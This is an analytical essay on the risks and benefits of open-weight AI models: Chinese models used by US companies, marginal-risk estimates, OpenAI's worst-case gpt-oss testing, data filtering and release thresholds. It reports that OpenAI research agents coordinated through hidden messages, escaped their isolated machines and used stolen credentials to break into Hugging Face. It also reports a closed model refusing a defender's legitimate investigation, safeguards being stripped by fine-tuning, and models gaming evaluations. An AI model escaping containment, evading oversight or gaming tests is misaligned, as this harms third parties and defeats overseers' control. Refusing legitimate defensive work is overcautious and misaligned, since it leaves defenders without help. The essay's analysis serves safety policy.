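The post was a reply to the investor Gavin Baker. TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised the exchange, reports that Baker thinks society can only confine a dangerous AI to a few companies and politicians or spread it as widely as possible, and that history gives little reason to trust a few people with absolute power. David Sacks, an investor who previously advised President Trump on AI, described the disagreement in similar terms. According to Kahn, Sacks wrote that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while opponents consider it "too powerful to centralize".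 Sacks also argued that a testing agency would create queues and protect Anthropic from smaller competitors.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, defends openness by comparing it to the printing press. In June, he called the Fable 5 order an attempt to keep control by blocking the spread of knowledge (TechCentral.ie, 2026). In the August dispute, he added that society needs AI systems with many different values for the same reason it needs varied news media.

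Opinions on both sides match financial interests. Amodei's company sells closed models. Mark Zuckerberg called concentration the biggest AI risk in an August essay (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*), and his company gives some models away and earns its money elsewhere.

The hosting market fits only part of Amodei's account. Many of the 25 hosts that offered DeepSeek's V4 Flash in November, such as Nebius, DeepInfra and Baseten, are specialised hosting companies, not frontier laboratories. None of them can deny V4 Flash to a customer who is willing to change hosts. The developer of a closed model can refuse a customer outright, even when chips are plentiful.

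Hugging Face needed an open-weight model in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Signal/Noise's *The Highlander Doesn't Own the Highlands* describes how the company first tried to investigate with a leading American model, which refused because it couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. A less cautious closed model might also have helped, but only its developer could have decided how cautious to make it.

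Amodei's account is more convincing about hardware suppliers. Nvidia sells chips to both closed developers and hosts, so it profits whichever kind of model customers prefer. But developers depend on chip owners whether or not they release their weights. According to Signal/Noise, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use 220,000 Nvidia chips, and either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. SpaceX owns xAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

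The two sides are also talking about different kinds of power. Releasing the weights widely spreads the power to decide who may use a model and what it will do. But it doesn't even out the power that comes from running AI on a huge scale, for instance with thousands of agents doing research or trading. Even if both have the weights, a laboratory with sixteen B200 chips can run one copy of K3, while someone with 220,000 equally capable chips could run 13,750.

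This also limits LeCun's analogy. Unlike a printed book, a downloaded copy of K3 can't be used without expensive hardware. And having many derived models doesn't guarantee a wide variety of values. More than 100,000 models are derived from Qwen and may share some of its biases, although their makers are free to change them.

### American companies and Chinese weights

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026) published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment.

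The chairs argue that models are harder to remove than equipment because people can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. Their best example is Cursor. According to Bot Mutiny, the public learned that Cursor's Composer 2 was built on a Chinese model only after an independent developer identified the base model.

The committees also report that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading model site in the previous year. In the latest independent ranking they examined, the best American open-weight model came tenth overall, behind six Chinese ones. Download counts don't measure regular use, since one person may download a model many times and another may run a single copy for thousands of customers. The three companies investigated were not a representative sample.

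DoorDash, the food-delivery company, gave the most useful evidence on how hard it is to stop using these models. It had deployed 25 Chinese model families in a "non-trivial" way, meaning it spent at least $5,000 running each. One of them was embedded in a larger system and could take up to six months to replace, but the company could move most other uses to another model almost immediately.

That is a real drawback, but a smaller one than the comparison with Huawei suggests. Carriers had to replace physical equipment, while DoorDash mostly has to change and test software. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights tomorrow, DoorDash could also keep running its current models while it looked for others, whereas Fable 5's customers lost their model in an evening. DoorDash would still lose access to future Chinese models, and its existing ones would gradually fall behind.

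The chairs believe that China is pursuing this dependence deliberately. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe a strategy of combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They also cite tighter licences and reports that Beijing may restrict overseas access to its best models. Depending on future releases is therefore risky, whether or not the Chinese companies publish weights to create dependence.

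Their twelve recommendations include:

- an American initiative to build open-weight models;
- a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product;
- systematic government testing of Chinese models;
- a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, with narrow exceptions, and in high-risk functions of critical infrastructure.

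Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity specialist at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley (*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026) that companies will always ignore security to save money at the start. The first recommendation addresses that problem more directly than a ban because it would give companies a cheap alternative.

### Does a downloaded model report back?

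People usually defend Chinese open-weight models by saying that a downloaded copy doesn't send data to its maker. This is true of the weights themselves, because only the software that runs them can open a network connection. Airbnb's Qwen models run on American infrastructure, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a contract with one.

In a 2025 report, the House Select Committee said that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. People who run DeepSeek's model on a private server instead of using the company's service don't need that infrastructure.

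But running a model locally doesn't make it safe to give the model access to everything. A model working as an agent with access to a web browser and company files could send out private information by mistake or because of something in its training. The user can prevent this by restricting the agent's network access. Code that comes with the weights also needs the same checks as any other downloaded software.

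### Political bias and hidden flaws

Running a model locally also does not remove biases it learned in training. The Select Committee claimed in 2025 that DeepSeek covertly alters its results to match Communist Party propaganda, as Chinese law requires. The committee is a political opponent of the Chinese government. As with the Kimi app's refusal, only a test of a downloaded copy could show whether the bias is in the weights.

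This bias would rarely matter to many companies, since customers seldom ask a support assistant like Airbnb's about subjects such as Tiananmen Square. Security flaws are a more general danger. The House chairs cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned a politically sensitive subject. A programmer could therefore get worse code because of a detail unrelated to the task.

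Such a flaw could be accidental, since training a model to avoid certain subjects might also make its other work worse whenever those subjects appear. Either way, the flaw would be hard to detect, because ordinary programming tests seldom include these subjects and the model would score well on them.

Random testing is a poor way to find a rare trigger. If a fraction *p* of requests contains the trigger, the chance that a test of *n* random requests includes it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one request in 100,000 contains the trigger, a test of 10,000 requests has a less than 10% chance of including it. Even if the test did include it, the tester would have to notice that the answer was worse than usual.

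Targeted tests work better. A company can add the names of sensitive places or groups to its normal programming requests and compare the results with those from the original requests. Customers of a closed model can do this too, but the developer may later change the model or its filters, while a downloaded copy stays as tested. If the company finds a flaw, it may be able to reduce it by fine-tuning its copy.

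People who buy a product built on the model may not know to run these tests. Cursor's customers at first had no reason to check Composer 2 for problems found in Chinese models. With the bill of materials that the House chairs propose, such customers would at least know what to test.

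## Does releasing weights add danger?

Anyone who downloads a model, including people who want to commit crimes, can change it and run it in private. Releasing the weights therefore makes some misuse easier, but how much harm it adds depends on what those people could already do. The evidence of added harm is strong for sexual deepfakes. For hacking and biological weapons, it consists mostly of laboratory tests and arguments about who gains more from access.

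### Six steps for estimating the added risk

Almost any capable model can help someone do harm, and so can a search engine. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask about marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Their method has six steps, and the table gives their answers from early 2024 for using AI to find software flaws that attackers could exploit.

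| Step | Question | Answer for flaw-finding in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Anyone from a lone hacker to a state could use a model to search for flaws |
| Existing risk | How serious is the threat without open models? | Attackers already have automated search tools and need only one good flaw |
| Existing defences | What protects people now? | Several layers of security, rewards for reporting flaws, and defenders' own search tools |
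| Evidence of added risk | What do open models make worse? | No known case of attackers succeeding this way with an open model |
| New defences | How easily could defenders adapt? | Fairly easily, because models can also help them find flaws and spot attacks |
| Uncertainties and assumptions | What could change the answer? | Defenders might lose their better access to tools, or fail to invest in using them |

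Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. They also checked seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. For example, a study might show that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous viruses, but not whether the same information is on the internet.

Some of the answers in the table are now out of date. Bengio and colleagues cite AI companies' security analyses, which indicate that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks. Models have also become much better at hacking.

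Kimi K3 did far worse than the leading closed models in this summer's government hacking tests, so by that measure it added no new capability. But the testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, which an attacker usually can't do. The right comparison is between K3 without restrictions and a closed model with its safeguards on. An attacker might well prefer K3, even though it is weaker, because it never refuses.

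Evidence for the fourth step is still limited and biased. AI companies find misuse by monitoring their own services, so they would miss an attacker who runs an open model on a private machine. The marginal risk in hacking is probably higher than it was in 2024, but the evidence doesn't support a precise estimate.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't weigh a release's risks against its benefits and doesn't cover threats that nobody has thought of. Zhang adds that people can compare marginal risks only if they agree on a baseline, which is often hard.

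### Why release adds risk at equal strength

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up its filters and monitoring. The model's training to refuse dangerous requests remains in the weights. However, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them expensive.

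Once one person removes a model's safeguards, many others can use the altered version. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models exist in versions with their safeguards deliberately disabled. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that people can also weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model on ordinary, harmless data. They also note that a closed service can mark its images and text as AI-made, while people who run an open model can drop the marks.

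A developer also can't withdraw a flawed open model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

These differences matter only to the extent that a closed service would have stopped people from misusing the model. Suppose 1,000 people want to use a model for an attack. Each has a 2% chance of success with the model's full help and a 0.5% chance without it.

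| Situation | Expected attacks if the model stays closed | Expected attacks if the weights are public | Added by release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The closed service blocks 90% of attackers | 6.5 | 20 | 13.5 |
| The closed service blocks 20% of attackers | 17 | 20 | 3 |
| An equally capable open model already exists | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The model is equally strong in every row. Releasing the weights adds a lot of risk when the closed service has good safeguards, little when attackers can get around those safeguards, and none when attackers already have an equally good open model. Developers often justify a release by arguing that such a model is already available.

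The added danger also depends on the model's size. Tse and colleagues think that for the largest open-weight models, it comes mainly from well-resourced groups, since only they have the computing power and expertise to modify and run such models. This is somewhat reassuring about amateurs, but less so about organised crime or states.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI ran the most thorough published test of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers usually test the model they are about to release, but an attacker can use a modified one. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore tried to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss-120b they could.

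The researchers assumed an attacker with expert knowledge and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain the model but couldn't create one like it from scratch. They first made a version that almost never refused requests. They then trained one version for biology, with access to a web browser, and another for hacking. The hacking version trained on 264 puzzles in which it had to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text.

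They compared the results with those of o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For biology, they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse and also tested three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Worst-case gpt-oss compared with | Biology | Hacking |
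|---|---|---|
| o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on the others | No better on any test |
| Other open-weight models | Usually the best, mostly by small margins | Not compared |
| Human experts | Better on some written questions, worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures | Expected to be far worse |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the worst-case model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

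Training gpt-oss for hacking barely improved its performance. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and it mostly failed for general reasons such as managing its time badly or giving up too early. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. Someone searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system probably couldn't without being noticed.

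OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the worst-case model did not reach the High level in either field. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add slightly to biological risk, because gpt-oss was a little better than existing open models.

Several choices could have made the test understate the worst case. The training sets were small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. The tools were basic, and most of the biology questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. OpenAI had removed hazardous documents from the original training data, and the researchers didn't try putting them back. They also gave the rival open models no extra training, which makes gpt-oss's advantage over them look larger than it would be after equal treatment. Finally, OpenAI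 was judging a product it wanted to release, and SecureBio's involvement is only a partial check on that.

### How small risks add up

The comparison with other open models has a more basic problem, because every release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose each new open model is 5% more capable at something dangerous than the best open model before it. After ten releases, the best one is 63% more capable than at the start, even though every developer could truthfully say that its own model added little. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend also looking at total risk. Bengio and colleagues give the same warning.

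This has probably already mattered in biology. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed model launched in July 2025, as High in biology. If open models trail by three to eight months in biology, as they do on most other tests, they reached the same level by about March 2026. We can therefore learn little from the gpt-oss result about the open-weight models of late 2026.

Bengio and colleagues, whose report involved more than 100 experts, don't recommend for or against open release. They write that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models that aren't capable enough to be dangerous. For more capable models, they say developers should test for risks, including those of modified versions, before release. They also say nobody knows how well technical safeguards for open models work against real attackers.

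They point out that closed weights can be stolen. A thief would have everything that someone who downloads open weights has, and the developer would have had no chance to prepare the model for release. As of December 2025, they knew of no confirmed theft, but they doubted that data centres could withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

### Harm that people have traced to open models

The best-documented harm is sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. Kapoor and colleagues applied their six-step framework to it and found considerable marginal risk, which they did not find for hacking.

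Before open image models existed, people made sexualised images of real people with photo editors and later with face-swapping programs. A single bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 such images of women. Open image models made the problem worse because users could adapt them to depict a particular person and then share the adapted version with people who had no technical skill. A closed image service can refuse requests for these images, but an open model can run on a laptop or even a phone, where nobody else sees the requests.

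New defences are also hard to find. Websites can take down the images and the adapted models, and lawmakers can punish the people who make and share them. But the original models are already on too many computers to withdraw, so safeguards in newer models won't stop people from using the old ones.

Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic images of child sexual abuse. This is direct evidence that releasing the weights changed which tools offenders use, but it doesn't show how many images they would have made otherwise. Bengio and colleagues say that such harms are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

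These image models are small and far from the frontier, so the case is an exception to the idea that a model's capability matters more than its openness. The models were good enough for the abuse years ago, and offenders needed one they could use without supervision.

Evidence on text models is weaker. Casper and colleagues cite research that found open-weight models fine-tuned for malicious tasks. This shows that people want such tools, but not that anyone carried out a serious attack that would have failed without them.

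### The break-in at Hugging Face

One of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 involved closed models. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, running with fewer safeguards than its public products, could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

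Copies of the model were working as agents on separate tasks, on computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. They found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store, and then to reach the internet through it. Many were stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and they looked for the answers online. On 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face passwords that people had accidentally published. Over the next two days, agents used these and several unknown flaws to take control of servers and collect more credentials.

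OpenAI's monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July, a week after the agents spread through Hugging Face's systems. An internal team had noticed some of the messages and internet access in late May, but the people leading the company's security response in early July didn't know how significant they were. OpenAI's technical report says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe.

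Hugging Face noticed the attack without knowing whose agents were carrying it out. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. Closed models' filters blocked the work because the records contained real attack commands, so the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving its systems.

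Some news reports gave GLM-5.2 a larger role than the disclosure does. Fortune (2026) wrote that Hugging Face used the model to detect the attack, and the headline of AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) credited it with helping to stop the agent. The disclosure says only that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack. Other AI software had flagged the attack, and the disclosure doesn't name the model that software used. OpenAI (2026) confirms that Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack and reconstructing it with open models when the two companies made contact.

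Even so, the case is good evidence that open weights can help defenders. Willison called it the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Hugging Face recommends that other defenders have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. But it also says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

A closed developer could meet part of this need without releasing weights. After the attack, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved security teams access to its models' hacking abilities. But a company has to apply before an emergency, and its data still goes to OpenAI.

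The incident also shows that keeping weights private doesn't make a model safe, since the attack began inside the developer's laboratory. But because the research model was closed, OpenAI could shut it down, encrypt it and restrict access to it. If the weights had been public, anyone could have kept running it without safeguards. OpenAI expects open models to reach similar abilities soon.

Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes people more likely to lose control of an AI system. Three of the eight contributors work for Zhipu, which publishes GLM-5.2, so the company has an interest in that finding. In the July statement that Anthropic published, however, Amodei lists serious alignment problems, meaning models that pursue goals their makers didn't intend, among the reasons open weights may be riskier. There is little direct evidence either way, but being able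 to recall a model is clearly more useful if it misbehaves on its own than if it only does what it is told.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Supporters of release often argue that defenders gain more than attackers from wide access to strong models. After the July break-in, Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere." Kapoor and colleagues suggest that defenders might gain more because they have better access to the systems they are protecting. As an example of AI helping defenders, Bengio and colleagues mention Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown flaws and reportedly foiled attempts to exploit one in 2025.

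The usual reply is that a defender has to fix every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one. Zhang adds that defenders often can't trust AI tools enough to use them in their most important systems. He also cites early polls in which experts increasingly expected attackers to have the advantage, at least in the short term. Amodei thinks wide access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, and wants to settle the question with tests.

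A simple calculation shows how both sides could be right. Suppose a program has ten flaws. Defenders find and fix each one with probability *d*, and attackers find each one with probability *a*. If the two searches are independent, the chance that attackers find at least one flaw that defenders missed is

1 − (1 − *a*(1 − *d*))¹⁰.

The table shows what happens if a new model makes both sides equally good at finding flaws.

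| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that attackers get in |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

Equal access helps attackers at first, and helps defenders only once the tools are so good that defenders miss almost nothing. Timing also matters, because two sides using the same open model will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders if they run it first. But many organisations install fixes late or never, which lowers *d* however good the model is. A small firm without security staff gains little from open weights, though the criminals attacking it may gain a lot.

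Biology may differ from software because repairs take much longer. A software company can write a fix in a day and send it to millions of computers. Amodei worries that sufficiently capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending people against it would take years. He considers Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up the development of Covid-19 vaccines, close to the best case for such a defence. Bengio and colleagues cite a study which found that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

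An attacker in biology also faces practical obstacles. Someone who knows how to make something may still be unable to make it, and even the worst-case gpt-oss was less able than experts to find mistakes in laboratory work. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which language models gave people little more help with planning a biological attack than the internet did, but those models were much weaker than today's. By 2025 several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

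Society can also make an attack harder at other points, for instance by requiring synthetic DNA companies to check orders for dangerous sequences. Such defences apply whether the attacker used an open model, a closed one or a library, but Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well they work against AI-assisted attacks.

The argument that public weights help defenders is also weaker for biology than for software because of the number of defenders. Millions of organisations have to defend their own computers, so wide access could help many of them. Far fewer laboratories develop vaccines or tests for new diseases, and a developer could check their identity and give them access to a closed model. Public weights would therefore help these laboratories less, while still helping attackers just as much.

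### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

If people can always retrain a model to stop refusing, it may be safer for developers to filter dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering can protect against harmful fine-tuning about ten times as effectively as safeguards added after training.

Filtering can also take little computing power. Casper and colleagues describe a filter that used less than 1% of the amount needed to train the model, although it threw out many harmless documents.

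Filtering training data doesn't always work, however. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous documents and roughly halved the amount of training data from several biology sources. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI hadn't halved. With refusals removed from both, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, so halving the data seems to have made little difference. The comparison tested only a mild measure, since about half of that data remained.

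Casper and colleagues think filtering training data works best when it removes a whole scientific field, and less well for narrow topics or for habits such as being rude. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Filtering also can't stop a model from looking things up. The worst-case version of gpt-oss got much of its improvement in biology from using a web browser.

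A filtered model is also less useful to honest specialists, and training a separate model for each group of users would cost far too much. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) as a way around this. Most of them work at AE Studio, a technology company that carried out the research with Anthropic.

GRAM adds small extra blocks, called modules, to each layer of an ordinary network, with one module for each sensitive subject. The output of the modified part of a layer is

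*h*ₒᵤₜ = *m*₁*E*₁(*h*ᵢₙ) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*ᵢₙ) + … + *m*ₙ*E*ₙ(*h*ᵢₙ).

Here *h*ᵢₙ is the layer's input, *E*₁ is the general-purpose block, and the other *E*s are the modules. Each *m* is 1 if its block is switched on and 0 if it is off, and *m*₁ is always 1.

When the network trains on general text, its general weights change as usual. When it trains on virology papers, the virology module is switched on and always changes, while the general weights change only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Most of the specialist knowledge therefore ends up in the module, and the developer can remove most of it by deleting the module after training. With four modules, each of which can be kept or deleted, one training run yields 16 possible versions of the model.

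Roland and colleagues measured what was left by how much training an ordinary model would have needed to predict text equally well. A score of 0.6 means 60% of the training the ordinary model received. They first trained a small model on children's stories with four removable topics. On topics they kept, GRAM scored 0.95, against 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered data. One removed topic, stories about deadlines, scored 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering. Removal is far from complete on this measure, partly because a model trained on other stories can predict much of a new one.

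They then trained a model with 800 million parameters on web pages, code and scientific papers. The removable subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering and did little harm to the model's general ability.

To imitate an attacker, the researchers also retrained the model on about half a million tokens from each removed subject. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering, and much better than unlearning, a method that tries to erase knowledge after training. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, having a module made a bigger difference as model size increased.

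These results are promising but far from proof that the method would protect a leading open model. Kimi K3 has 560 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study. Roland and colleagues say that an attacker with much more data or computing power could probably recover some of the knowledge, even from a filtered model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that the experiments measured how well the models predict text, not whether they can do real tasks. It also says that some dangerous knowledge may be too mixed up with general knowledge to remove. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

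Amodei nevertheless mentions this research as a possible way to make open weights safer. A developer could publish the model without the sensitive modules and keep the complete version for approved users. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a similar plan for models made of many experts, such as K3. The developer steers hazardous knowledge into certain experts during training and removes those experts before release.

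Both plans would restore some of the control that a developer normally gives up by releasing weights, but would also take away some of the benefit. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 because it could analyse real attacks without anyone's permission. If Zhipu had cut the model's knowledge of hacking before publishing it, Hugging Face might have needed to ask a closed developer for help.

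## Up to what capability should weights be released?

Publishing a weak model's weights does little harm, but nobody can take back a dangerous model's weights once they are out. Many people therefore think developers should publish weights only up to some level of dangerous ability. Others think there should be no such limit, or that governments should test all capable models, whether or not their weights are public.

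### How the threshold view developed

OpenAI acted on an early version of the threshold view in February 2019. It announced GPT-2 but published only a much smaller version, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and would now count as tiny, so the episode shows the risk of setting the threshold too low.

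Seger, Dreksler and colleagues set out the view at length in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. They accepted that openness has brought large net benefits for most software and most AI, but argued that some models likely to arrive soon could pose risks extreme enough to outweigh those benefits. Developers shouldn't release such models openly, they argued, "at least not initially", but could still provide some of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as by giving outside researchers special access.

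Amodei took much the same position before a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. He said that the benefits of small and medium-sized open models might outweigh their drawbacks, but that he was very concerned about where open models were heading as they grew. His "red herring" remark two years later was about competition, so it doesn't conflict with his testimony.

In an executive order, President Biden asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to study models with widely available weights. Its July 2024 report found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with warning signs set in advance, and restrict access to weights if the evidence justified it. The NTIA therefore accepted that there might be a level of capability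 above which access should be restricted, but it didn't specify one. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025.

Mark Zuckerberg moved towards the threshold view as Meta's plans grew more ambitious. In his July 2024 letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he argued that open models would be safer than the alternatives. A year later, in *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The change was smaller than it looks, because he had already said in an April 2024 interview that Meta wouldn't release a model if doing so seemed irresponsible.

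### The case for no ceiling

Zuckerberg's 2024 letter contains two arguments that apply at any level of capability. One is that closed weights won't stay secret from rival states, whose spies can steal a file that fits on a small drive. A capability limit on releases would then deprive honest users of the model without keeping it from the most dangerous attackers. The other is that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep small groups of criminals in check.

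The argument about theft is reasonable for states but not for a lone criminal, who probably couldn't steal the weights but could easily download them once released. The argument about computing power applies better to hacking than to biology. A government with more chips can search its software for flaws faster than a criminal can, but it can't make and distribute a vaccine in a week.

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching group fast.ai, argued in a 2023 essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, that letting only licensed companies hold the most powerful models would give those companies and their governments enormous power over everyone else. This objection gets stronger as models improve, because more capable models give their owners more power. People who want a capability limit on released weights therefore also need some way to restrain the companies whose models exceed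 it.

The open letter of July 2026 that Microsoft hosts comes close to rejecting a capability ceiling. Its signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but name no capability level at which developers should stop releasing them. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", which leaves room for later ones, and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

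Waiting for demonstrated harm is sensible when a mistake can be reversed. Özcan and colleagues argue that waiting could do damage here, because developers may learn that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after people have downloaded and misused it. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about who has to prove their case before a release.

### Testing every capable model alike

Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* argues for the same tests for open and closed models from any country. An independent body would test each capable model for hacking ability, help with biological weapons and the risk of escaping human control. Companies could sell or use the model in the United States only if it passed, and regulators could withdraw it from the market if later tests found a flaw. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry body for this, like the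 one that oversees American stockbrokers. A bill, the Great American AI Act, would instead have CAISI, the government's testing centre, run a network of approved auditors.

Withdrawing an open model from the market would stop law-abiding companies from using it, but the copies would remain. A test that ignores openness has to either include a model's safeguards or leave them out, and either choice can give the wrong result. Suppose a model would cause 100 units of harm without safeguards but only 10 as a closed service with them, and the regulator permits 20. If the test includes the safeguards, the model passes, even though anyone with the weights could remove them and cause all 100 units. If the test leaves them out, the model fails, and the public loses a closed service that would have been within the limit.

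The regulator could avoid both errors by testing what an attacker could use, which is the closed service with its safeguards and the open model without them. The same limit would then apply to everyone, but open models would reach it at a lower level of ability. Tse and colleagues make a similar recommendation in the risk framework that Zhipu and Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, published in November 2026. They think open models should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower measured capability than closed ones.

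### Drawing the line by training computation

The European Union's AI Act takes into account the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It exempts developers from some of its technical documentation requirements if they release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use. These developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

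The exemption does not apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack, just as a closed developer must. The developer may still publish the weights. It can argue that a model above the threshold doesn't pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can decide that a model below the threshold does.

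Counting operations has the advantage that a developer can estimate the number before training starts. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each active parameter and each token of training text. A model with 104 billion active parameters, like Kimi K3, would therefore cross the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Zhipu trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens, and a model of K3's size trained on that many would be well over the threshold.

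But computation is a poor measure of danger. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro falls just under the limit and GPT-5 far over it, although CAISI found them about equally capable. As training methods improve, developers will build more capable models without exceeding the limit, and distillation lets them copy abilities from another company's model. The small image models that people use to make sexual deepfakes are far below any such limit.

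Lowering the limit would cover more of the dangerous models but also many harmless ones. The limit is more useful for deciding which models to examine more closely than which weights a developer may publish.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

Tests measure danger more directly, but companies choose different tests and thresholds. Özcan and colleagues compare two decisions from 2025. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 might give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it kept the weights closed and added safeguards. DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general tests. Those tests don't measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous. Outsiders couldn't check, because Anthropic hadn't disclosed its specific tests and thresholds.

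Companies don't always report whether they follow their own rules either. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released its Llama 4 models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. OpenAI was more careful when it postponed its open-weight model in 2025 for more safety testing, but that decision was voluntary too.

A model can also pass a test without being safe. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Even when a model does neither, a test shows only the abilities that testers managed to elicit. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to attack their own models before release, by fine-tuning them for harm and editing their weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They cite evidence that the gap between a model's dangerous abilities with and without safeguards grows as models get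 larger. If so, testing only the version with safeguards will understate the danger more as models grow.

### Abilities that grow after release

People who download a model can improve it with fine-tuning, better software for running agents, or access to search engines and laboratory databases. A model could be below a danger threshold at release and above it a year later without any help from its developer.

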